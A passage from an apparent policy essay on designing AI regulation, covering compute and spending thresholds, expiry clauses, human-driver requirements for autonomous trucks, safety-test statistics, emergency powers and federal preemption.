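The American bill's one-way power protects small companies but could leave out dangerous models. Ball estimates that training methods become about 400 percent more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. The department couldn't lower the threshold to cover it. Even a company the bill already covered would have to apply its safety plan only to models above the threshold, so a successor to o1-mini could be exempt.

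Lawmakers could avoid this by having the compute threshold fall automatically as training becomes more efficient, so that equally capable models stay covered, and having the financial threshold rise as the industry grows. The financial threshold might be set at 5 percent of what the largest developer spends on AI, which is $1 billion if that developer spends $20 billion and $3 billion if it spends $60 billion. Small companies would stay exempt without having to lobby for it. Regulators would still need a power like the European Commission's to cover a small company's model when tests showed it was dangerous.

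Expiry dates could keep both kinds of exception tied to current evidence. If officials raised a threshold, the increase would lapse after two years unless they published new evidence that the exempted models were safe. If they regulated a small company's model, that decision would also lapse unless new tests showed that the danger remained. Whoever wanted an exception would then have a reason to produce evidence. An expiry date on the whole law would be worse, because developers could end the law by blocking its renewal.

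### Rules that reserve work for people

A similar approach would work for rules that protect displaced industries. Suppose a state requires a human driver in every autonomous truck. The law could say which accidents the driver is supposed to prevent, and lapse after three years unless regulators found that trucks with drivers were safer than trucks without them. Neither the union nor the trucking companies should choose the people who collect the data. The state would also have to let some trucks run without a driver, because regulators couldn't compare the two under a complete ban.

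Safety tests should measure events that happen often enough to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The million miles of truck tests that California requires are too few to compare deaths, but regulators could compare more common events, such as minor collisions and failures to stop for emergency vehicles. For AI therapy, regulators could have clinicians check how often chatbots and human therapists miss signs that a patient is suicidal.

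Expiry dates have a poor record with professional licensing. Many American states began requiring periodic reviews of their licensing boards in the 1970s, but legislatures often ignored recommendations to abolish them. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in 2015 that states had removed a licensing requirement for an occupation only eight times in 40 years. Members of a profession care far more about renewing its licensing rules than anyone else does. An AI rule should therefore lapse unless regulators can publish evidence that a court would accept, and a vote to renew it shouldn't be enough.

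Letting a rule lapse completely could be dangerous if the evidence was unclear. The state could instead move to supervised use, as Utah has done with prescriptions, and loosen the supervision as results came in. It could also deal with lost income separately. Anthropic's June essay suggests wage insurance, which would pay people part of the difference when they had to take a lower-paid job. Drivers would then have less reason to present a demand for income as a demand for safety, though few would give up a secure job for a temporary payment.

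### Whether there is time for these safeguards

These designs could take effect too late to prevent a disaster. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so a bill passed in March 2027 would mostly take effect in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Amodei thinks AI could match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two.

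Some of the safeguards would take longer to set up than others. Congress could write random assignment of evaluators and a fee formula into the law, and officials could publish their reasons from the first day. Training evaluators and developing good tests will take years, but any serious oversight system needs both, whether or not industry has captured it. Until there are enough evaluators on the list, developers could keep the ones they already use, provided that CAISI repeated some of the tests.

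Officials can also use emergency powers before a court rules, as they would under the SAFE draft. They could take a dangerous model off the market immediately, but the order would expire after 30 days unless they persuaded a court to extend it. This meets Mowshowitz's demand that the government be able to act before arguing its case in court, and it limits how long officials could punish a company they disliked. Such an order wouldn't help with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or with a danger that nobody had noticed.

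Preemption is the one step Congress should not rush. Khan warns that if a federal law overrode state laws at once but took years to start working, developers would face neither state nor federal rules in the meantime. The three federal bills avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place. A later bill could wait to override a state's audit requirement until federal evaluators had begun work. Developers who wanted a single national standard would then have a reason to help build it quickly.
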